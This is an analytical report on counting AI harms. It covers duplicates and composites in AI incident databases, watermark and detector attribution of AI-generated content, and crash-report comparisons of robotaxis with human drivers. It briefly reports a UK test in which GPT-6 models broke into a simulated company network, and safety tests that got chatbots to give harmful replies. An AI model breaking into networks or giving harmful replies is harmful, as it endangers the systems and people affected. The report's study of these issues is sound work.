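A database that misses most harms can still list the same harm many times. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended their search for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm to the OECD monitor. They limited the search to American incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

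They then removed duplicates and composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a particular event. This left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases included four harms because one was a murder-suicide.

Most of the inflation comes from events that return to the news repeatedly. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days after it first appears, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. This works for short-lived stories, but a suicide may be reported when the family speaks out, when they sue, when the company settles, and in later articles about chatbots and mental health. The monitor's check for similar entries should catch some of these repeats, but it evidently missed many.

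The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because editors group the articles by hand, but only six of its 12 matching entries for 2025 were individual cases. Three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a survey of chatbot characters designed to promote harms such as suicide.

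A language model estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for these 12 entries, almost all of them from the OpenAI statement and the survey of characters. The OpenAI statement gives the number of users who brought up suicide, which is closer to exposure than to harm, and does not establish that ChatGPT answered any of them badly.

Depending on the method of counting, the same kind of harm grew threefold or many thousandfold in a year:

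| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |

Individual cases are the most sensible thing to count here, and they tripled in both databases. This agreement is weak evidence of a real threefold rise, because the counts are tiny and the databases share many sources. One more case in the OECD monitor for 2024 would have reduced the growth in its count from 3-fold to 1.5-fold.

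The larger database had fewer usable cases. Cleaning left three cases from the OECD monitor's 77 entries for 2025 and six from the AI Incident Database's 12.

The inflation from duplicate entries also grew, from 8 entries per individual case in the OECD monitor in 2024 to about 26 in 2025. An analyst who assumed that duplicates would cancel out and compared the raw totals for the two years would have overestimated the growth in recorded cases by a factor of about three. Duplicates probably increased because lawsuits and growing public interest kept old cases in the news. If so, the inflation will be worst for the harms that people worry about most.

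### Entries that are not harms

Some entries do not describe a harm. One entry in the OECD monitor from 1 December 2026 combines two unrelated events. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a test in the UK. In the second, attackers used AI tools to breach the Canadian government's real networks. The monitor labels the combined entry an incident and gives its location as the UK. The Canadian attack also has a separate entry on the same day, so a simple count gives two incidents when there was one real attack and one test.

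The monitor's hazards are even less like a record of near misses. Six of the 17 entries at the top of the list on 2 December were hazards, and all six were warnings, forecasts or announcements. They included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to cover some of these entries, but a count of them will rise whenever more people make predictions about AI, even if the danger hasn't changed.

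In the AI Incident Database, the more likely error is accepting a false allegation. Most of the titles in Atherton's batch include a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". This caution is sensible, especially for deepfakes, because people and chatbots can mistake real footage for AI-generated footage. In one entry, Grok reportedly dismissed a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister as a deepfake. In another, Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed a genuine photograph of a graveyard in Iran to an unrelated disaster. If a newspaper had believed Grok about the video, the database could have added an entry for a nonexistent deepfake.

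Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, argue that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Often nobody can establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Companies know more than journalists, but their logs may be incomplete or lost, so mandatory reporting would not fully solve the problem. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording how certain each fact is, so analysts can separate what is known from what is only likely.

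### What the databases are good for

The people who run these databases mostly do not defend them as measures of how often harms occur. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where investigators study each accident so that the whole industry can avoid repeating it. This use does not require a representative sample. In a case from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's error was ordinary, but it became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Other schools can learn from this case regardless of how often such incidents happen.

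Collections of cases can also reveal kinds of harm missing from existing classifications. After reading their 499 incidents, Li and colleagues added one such harm, in which AI-written material overwhelms places meant for human work. For example, several magazines had received so many poor AI-written submissions that they stopped accepting work online.

However, the comparison with aviation has a serious weakness because news stories rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database falls short of its original purpose for this reason. They mention one exception, the first case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The researcher Carl Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk in that case only because official investigators had published detailed reports. Companies could supply similar detail about other incidents, but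 few do. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the law, because a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to hand it over to the people suing it.

Richards and colleagues propose using the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI incidents. They analysed 962 incidents, of which 48 had a formal response, usually from the company involved. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system often drew little or no response. Deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws.

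These findings are useful as descriptions of particular cases, but Richards and colleagues say that the patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general. For example, a public statement from a company gives journalists a reason to write about an incident, so incidents without a response may be less likely to enter the database. In that case, the figure of 48 out of 962 would overstate how often companies respond.

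McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, is less careful than Atherton about frequency and calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". If that means it measures how many harms occur, the Kosovo entries refute the claim, since a tenth of the entries added over three months came from one editor's curiosity.

A more modest claim is that the databases give a lower bound on the true number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues think this is reasonable for most kinds of harm, even with some overcounting, because so many harms go unrecorded. The claim holds only if undercounting is at least as large as overcounting. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries but only four actual harms, or about 19 entries per harm. The number of entries is therefore a valid lower bound only if no more than about one harm in 19 reaches the monitor.

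This is almost certainly true of harmful chatbot conversations, because there were probably millions of them. It may be false for deaths that lead to a lawsuit against a chatbot's maker, since such lawsuits usually make the news. The cleaned figure of four is much safer, if the allegations behind it are correct.

Lower bounds also cannot be used to rank harms by how common they are. The databases contain at least 316 incidents in which AI sexualised children and at least 79 involving addiction or compulsive use. Both figures would be correct even if compulsive use were a hundred times as common as the sexualisation of children.

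## Which AI systems can harmful content be traced back to?

Deepfakes make up much of the public AI incident databases, but the people who report them often cannot tell which AI system made them. Counting such harms by system requires a provenance method, a technique for establishing whether an AI system made a piece of content and, if so, which one. Some methods can identify a company or model, while others can only classify content as "AI" or "not AI". All of them miss some content, and how much they miss depends partly on which system made it.

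### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard for signing it is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an image generator that follows the standard attaches a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, later edits and any use of AI. The company signs the manifest cryptographically and binds it to the file. Anyone can use free software to check who issued the manifest and whether someone has tampered with it.

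A manifest can identify a system precisely. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, a check on an image returns the issuer (OpenAI), the model and the time the image was made, to the second. The result does not identify the user, and OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or a creator from it.

The signature makes it hard to blame the wrong company, so false attributions should be rare. But missed attributions are common, because a file loses its manifest when someone screenshots it, re-encodes it or uploads it to most platforms. A file without a manifest could come from a generator that never attaches one, from a generator that always does, or from an ordinary camera.

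### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's SynthID, embeds an imperceptible signal in an image, video or sound recording, and a matching detector can find it. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the detector can still recover the signal after someone has cropped, compressed or screenshotted the file.

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. A positive result means that a model using SynthID probably made or edited the file, but the result alone does not show which of the four companies the model came from. OpenAI's own checking tool looks only for OpenAI's marks, so it can help narrow the possibilities but does not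 always identify the model. Attribution was simpler in April 2026, the month before OpenAI adopted SynthID. Fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2026) could name Google's video model as the source of a fake clip that month after Gemini, Google's chatbot, found the watermark.

DeepMind's researchers reported that a version of SynthID for partner companies caught 99.72% of watermarked images even under the worst alterations they tried, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unwatermarked ones. Those figures come from Google's own test and do not cover the public detector. Results were worse when Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 13 AI providers with the human rights organisation WITNESS in August 2026. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six providers' detectors, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

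False alarms also happen. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but Google reports a million checks a day. If most of the files had no watermark, a false-alarm rate of even 0.1% would mean up to 1,000 false alarms daily.

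Restricted access also makes it harder to count the content that can be traced to each system. Google bans bulk checks on its public site, and OpenAI strictly limits how many files a developer can submit unless it approves a higher limit. A journalist can check one suspicious picture, but a researcher needs the company's permission to check 100,000 posts.

Text is harder to watermark. SynthID for text slightly shifts a model's probabilities for the next word, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that detection requires a long passage. A scam message or a fake review may be too short. Watermarking text is also new. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised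 to watermark text from future Claude models.

### Detectors and fingerprints

Statistical detectors do not need the provider's help. Their developers train a classifier on large collections of AI-generated and human-made examples to distinguish the two. Anyone with access to a detector can run it on any file, but most detectors only estimate whether AI was involved.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested how well six systems detect AI-generated images, using about 21,700 images from the social network X. Half were AI-generated, and half were real pictures posted with misleading captions. The most accurate system, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, detected 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. Google's Gemma 3 detected 70% but wrongly flagged 31%. A specialised detector called RINE detected 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but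 only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false alarm rate stayed near 30%.

A manual check confirmed only 91% of the test's "AI-generated" image labels, so the detectors may be somewhat better than they appear. Labeling errors could not easily explain why RINE got so much worse, however. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to newer image generators, whose output lacks the visual cues that RINE had learned from older ones. A count that relies on such a detector is therefore most likely to miss images from the newest generators.

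Detectors also do worse on low-quality copies and on material unlike their training data. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its experts analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as these. It describes the problem as especially serious outside rich countries.

For text, the Reuters Institute reports that a detector called Pangram tends to score very well in independent evaluations but still makes mistakes, and that detectors work better on longer texts. The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) describes three detectors that classified authentic writing as AI-generated, then offered to "humanise" it for a fee, when fact-checkers at the news agency AFP tested them in four languages. A count based on such tools would be mostly false attributions.

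Model fingerprints could help identify which AI model produced a piece of content, not just whether AI produced it. A fingerprint is a statistical pattern typical of one model's output, present even without a watermark. But a classifier can only learn the fingerprints of models whose output it was trained on. If it must choose from a list, it will attribute an image from an unlisted generator to a listed one. The classifier that distinguished five coding agents had the same limitation.

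*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) addresses the harder task of identifying one generator's images when the rest may come from generators unknown to the classifier. The paper describes itself as probably the first academic study to do so, especially for commercial models such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Companies likely have their own systems but have not published their designs or tests, so outsiders lack the error rates needed to correct a count based on those systems.

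### Providers' logs

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can log what each user generates. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that such logs could link a harmful image to an account after someone reports it. Logs are the only one of these traces that can lead to a user, but people outside the company cannot read them.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented journalists. Ahmed (2026) notes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Their readers had little chance of connecting the stories to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could, presumably because it could examine the operatives' account activity.

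Open-weight models leave no usage logs with a provider, because people can download them and run them on their own computers. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) warns that small models of this kind can support covert influence operations without any oversight. A list of operations compiled from companies' reports will therefore feature the companies that keep logs, search them and publish what they find. The same campaign run on an open-weight model would probably be missing from the list or appear with no model named.

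### Which generators mark their output

Metadata and watermarks help only if a provider adds them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, generated pictures with 50 popular image systems and searched the files, documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems, or 38%. The share depended heavily on where the system's underlying model came from:

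| Type of system | Systems with marks |
|---|---|
| Provider uses its own model | 8 of 10 |
| Provider uses another company's model through an online connection | 6 of 15 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 2 of 10 |
| Provider uses someone else's model under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

Even these figures overstate how widely images are marked, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 relied on metadata, which is easy to lose. However, the team could have missed a watermark if it had no public detector and the provider did not mention it.

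Six systems contained an invisible watermark that their providers had not disclosed. It came from a software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open-weight image models, use in their models. Such a mark can be traced to the library and perhaps to a family of models, but not to the app that made the picture. Many other apps built on the same two developers' models had no detectable mark.

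In a newer, smaller audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026 and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. The other two came from Luma, which used only a visible watermark. This result does not show that marking has risen from 38% to nearly 90% across the industry, because most of the ten tools are well-known products, and the 2025 study had already found marks in eight of the ten systems whose providers used their own models.

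The audit also found SynthID in an image from Runway, which is not one of the four companies that Google's detector lists, possibly because Runway's service was using a partner's model. If so, a count based on watermarks would attribute the image to the model's maker, while one based on signed metadata might attribute it to Runway.

### What happens after upload

The audit then tested whether social media platforms would recognise the files. The team posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked a day later for automatic AI labels. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Adding up the results for the seven tools that could make both an image and a video shows large differences:

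| Tool | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | 1 of 7 |

If people posted equal numbers of harmful fakes made with Gemini and Kling, a count of labelled posts could include seven times as many from Gemini. The exact ratio is unreliable because it comes from one image and one video per tool. But the gap makes sense because Gemini's files carried signed metadata and SynthID, while Kling's had only ordinary metadata and a visible watermark.

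Platforms do not always label AI-generated content, even when it is well marked. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled OpenAI's files, although these also carried signed metadata and SynthID. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, reports that Instagram recognised some images from its parent company's Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they were not checking the metadata field that Meta uses.

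Most platform labels do not name the tool used to make the content, but X and TikTok have separate labels for content from their own AI products, Grok and CapCut. Someone who collects labelled deepfakes on X can therefore attribute those made with Grok more easily than those made with its competitors.

Labelling rates also change quickly. In a March 2026 audit by Indicator, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with those companies' tools. Five files are too few for a precise rate, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The number of labelled deepfakes on Instagram could therefore have grown several-fold over those six months even if people had not posted more deepfakes.

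Platforms also affect what later investigators can find. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect. Visible watermarks can disappear too. Abrar, writing for the fact-checking group Dismislab, found a fake war video with the name of Veo, Google's video generator, in one corner, but resized copies on Facebook no longer showed the name. Anyone who first saw one of those copies would have had less reason to connect the video to Google.

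### Correcting for a detector's errors

If a detector's error rates are known, a researcher can estimate how much AI content it missed. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged items are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

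Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a large set of images and has a specificity of 98%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true share of AI-generated images is 0.10 / 0.78, or about 13%. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the true share is 0.10 / 0.38, or about 26%. Researchers cannot determine the sensitivity from the flagged images.

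A detector's sensitivity, meaning the share of AI-generated images it catches, often differs between AI models. If it catches 80% of images from an older model and 40% from a newer one, its overall sensitivity depends on how many images each model made. A researcher who is trying to find out which model people use more doesn't know this yet, so they can only conclude that the true share of AI-generated images is somewhere between 13% and 26%.

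Estimated trends can be wrong in the same way. If the true share of AI images rises from 13% to 20% while everyone moves from the older model to the newer one, the flagged share falls from 12% to 9.6%. AI images then seem rarer even though they have become about 50% more common.

A method that is more sensitive to one model's output than to another's can also reverse their ranking, even if it identifies the model and never makes a false attribution. Unequal recording had the same effect on the invented systems A and B.

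Results from real detectors can be much harder to correct than those from the hypothetical one that flagged 12% of the images. With its error rates for late 2025, RINE would flag about 30% of a collection with no AI images and about 39% of a collection with only AI images. The flagged share would therefore rise by only about nine percentage points as the true share went from 0% to 100%. If RINE flagged 35% of a collection, the corrected share would be about 54%. With its sensitivity from early 2023 and the same specificity, the corrected share would be 11%.

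Researchers can measure sensitivity for each model by generating test images. The error rates must come from material similar to what the researchers want to count, but fresh test images may be easier to detect than the compressed and cropped copies that circulate online. Researchers also can't test every modified version of an open-weight model.

### Sora, Veo and Grok in Community Notes

Chrysidis and colleagues also counted which AI systems people name when they correct misleading posts on X. Their data come from Community Notes, a feature that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts, and run to January 2026. Among mentions of specific AI systems in notes about videos, the shares were:

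| System | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Grok | 39.4% |
| Sora | 37.2% |
| ChatGPT | 12.1% |
| Gemini | 4.6% |
| Veo | 4.1% |

The study presents these figures as a description of the notes, but readers could easily mistake them for a ranking of the tools behind fake videos. Grok's first place doesn't establish that it made the most fake videos, because many notes mention Grok or ChatGPT only because the writer had asked the chatbot whether a video was real and linked to its answer. If just 6% of Grok's mentions were of this kind, removing them would put Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in first place.

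The study's other percentages suggest that such mentions are common. About three in ten of the notes that name an AI system are about real videos, which no AI system made, with misleading captions. Some of these videos may be misclassified, but the share is far above the 6% that would be enough to erase Grok's lead.

Chatbots are also unreliable at identifying AI-generated videos. In a test by the media-rating company NewsGuard, Grok failed to recognise 95% of Sora's videos and ChatGPT missed 92%, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports. They did much better when Sora's watermark was visible, and NewsGuard found that they usually cited it as evidence. Notes that rely on chatbots will therefore tend to identify Sora's videos only when the watermark is still there.

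Sora's lead over Veo is more convincing because Sora has nine times as many mentions. The true order would be reversed only if Veo were less than a ninth as likely as Sora to be named. If every mention of Gemini referred to a video made with Google's tools, the gap would shrink to about fourfold. That is smaller than the sevenfold difference in labelling between Gemini and Kling, although platform labels and users' notes are different kinds of record.

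Another reason notes might have missed Veo is that Google added video checks to the Gemini app only in December 2025, a month before the data end. Until then, ordinary users mostly had to rely on a visible watermark or find the original post.

The larger problem is that about 88% of the notes on AI-generated videos don't name a system. The study's percentages imply roughly 770 mentions of Sora, 85 of Veo and 9,700 notes that name no system. Veo would match Sora's total if its videos accounted for about 700 more of those 9,700 notes than Sora's did, a difference of only seven percentage points. The notes show only that users named Sora more often, though it may well have made more of the fake videos.

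## Do crash reports show which automated driving systems are safer?

Companies rarely have to report the harms their chatbots or image generators cause, but in the United States they must report many crashes that involve automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began requiring these reports in June 2021 through a Standing General Order. A crash qualifies only if the automation was on at some point within 30 seconds of the crash, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

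The order covers vehicles with automated driving systems and vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving, at least under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over.

### Different thresholds

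The rules are stricter for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 and raised the threshold for both groups:

| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away | Report | Report only until June 2025 |
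| Other property damage | Until June 2025, report any. Since then, report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

Operators used to have to report when another car gently bumped a waiting robotaxi, but now they often don't. Such bumps may have made up a large part of the older data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that the automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025, but the rule changed during that period, so the new reporting threshold may explain some of the fall.

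Reporting continued into the second half of 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a data file that runs to August. The government has to approve the data collection every three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate it for another three.

### Which crashes a carmaker hears about

A company can only report the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators run their own fleets and can monitor each car through its sensors. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, so a maker may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits crash data. NHTSA warns that a maker with good data transmission may report more crashes than others because it learns of more.

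The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that Ford did not learn about immediately. In February 2024, a Ford with BlueCruise on hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Ford with BlueCruise on killed two people in a similar crash in Philadelphia. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the second about a month after it happened, when the agency's investigators asked about it.

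The Philadelphia car had automatically called the emergency services and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not indicate whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's separate programmes for collecting driving data did not transmit airbag deployments. According to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash without Ford's help. Ford took this long to learn of crashes that killed three people, so it has probably missed some less serious ones altogether.

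Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next highest carmaker reported 99, and Ford reported 35. Tesla gave transmitted data as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford did so for only two. One involved a test vehicle, and the driver had also reported the other crash.

The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain a gap this large. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, had the equipment for Level 2, which means many non-Tesla cars could also have had such crashes.

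However, data transmission probably does not explain Tesla's whole lead. Excluding every crash for which it received transmitted data, Tesla still reported about 415, four times as many as the next carmaker. The rest of the lead could come from heavier use or from a more dangerous system. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers. The order doesn't require companies to report those miles, so its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

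A 2024 study cited by the NTSB instead compared similar Nissans and BMWs with and without Level 2. Cars with Level 2 did not crash less often than those that only had safety features such as automatic braking. This is evidence about whether Level 2 makes driving safer, but it does not show which company's system is safest.

### Ranking companies by raw count

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warned that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", because a single crash can produce several. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, started with 1,692 records for automated driving systems and found only 977 separate incidents. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported each Cruise crash.

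The team then removed another quarter of the incidents, mostly because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no real crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged that only 159 were serious enough that an ordinary driver might have told the police:

| Company | All crashes | Possibly reportable to police |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 |
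| Others | 54 | 10 |

Waymo has 3.5 times as many crashes as Cruise in the first column but only 1.8 times as many in the second. Neither column adjusts for mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) does, using mileage data from Californian regulators for the two companies' early driverless service. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and Cruise had considerably more. Waymo was therefore probably safer than Cruise despite having more crashes in the table, although some of the difference may be due to where they drove.

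Ranking Waymo against Tesla by the number of crashes they report makes even less sense. If a Waymo robotaxi and a Tesla on Autopilot had each scraped a bumper in 2024, only Waymo would have had to report its crash.

Narrowing the data can introduce new errors. Jang found that when the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in crashes from 2021 to 2024 returns 456 results, 455 of them Waymo's. An analyst could easily mistake these for a sample of the whole driverless industry.

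Towing is also a poor measure of how serious a crash was, because operators recover any robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's data, the automated vehicle alone needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless cars had no serious reversing crashes.

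Researchers can avoid some of these errors by reading the written account of each crash, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. According to Lambert, Tesla withholds the account in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert is trying to identify Tesla's fatal crashes by matching their places and times with local news reports, which works only for crashes that the press covered.

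### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Unequal recording also affects comparisons with human drivers, where it makes the automated systems look worse. Operators must report even fairly minor crashes, whereas people often do not call the police. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported.

In data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo cars operating without a human driver had 372 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. A direct comparison of these rates would be misleading, because it would make Waymo appear to crash about 80% more often than people.

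To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Only 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars met this standard, even with doubtful cases included. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

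The test is subjective, and the accounts often lack detail. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against a separate field that records whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes were reported to the police. But by those percentages, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted.

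Jang gave a similar task to a language model and found a likely reason. The model classified nearly half of the crashes for which a police agency was named as not reportable, almost always because the written account didn't mention the police.

Even so, this weakness is very unlikely to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its 372 driverless crashes (55%) were reportable, instead of 17%.

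### Waymo's correction

Waymo's own researchers leave the robotaxi crash counts as they are and increase the figures for human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) start from police records and state mileage data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places, then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

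Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so it divides the recorded rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by a factor of 1.47. It does not make this kind of correction to the human rates of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles:

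| Outcome | Waymo | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, with correction | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Any injury, without correction | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo publishes the other rows, and the second is the first without the correction. The correction accounts for eight of the 82 percentage points, so Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on it.

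Teoh and colleagues consider this kind of correction reasonable, but note that it assumes the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor ones that operators do report. Waymo also acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so a national figure may not fit the cities where it operates.

The choice of area can affect the human crash rate more than the correction does. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. The studies also cover different years and use different mileage data. Even with these lower human rates, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers across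 all its cities.

Police records also vary from state to state. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes because Californian records miss many crashes that only damage property. These missing crashes could help explain why Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco but 76% below it in Phoenix. In San Francisco, 53% of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Missing records of minor Californian crashes would create such a difference, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports may also contribute.

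### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty. Teoh and colleagues found that the robotaxi had no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes, and they call this a statistical bias in the injury figures. In Jang's sample of more serious driverless crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with passengers and 14% of those without.

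Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, such as cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles. It also points out that crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by about as much as injury crashes. This argument is strong because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside the car.

A rough calculation also suggests that empty cars can explain only part of the difference. If all the crashes in Jang's sample had caused injuries as often as those with passengers did, the number of crashes with injuries would have been about 56% higher. Even if Waymo's injury rate were raised by 56% and the human rate were not corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 59% lower.

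These comparisons are with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted, so they don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver.

### What is still missing

Researchers have more sources of evidence on Waymo's crashes than on most other AI harms: mandatory crash reports, known mileage, police data on human drivers, and insurance claims, which do not depend on what Waymo tells NHTSA. A study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo took part, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

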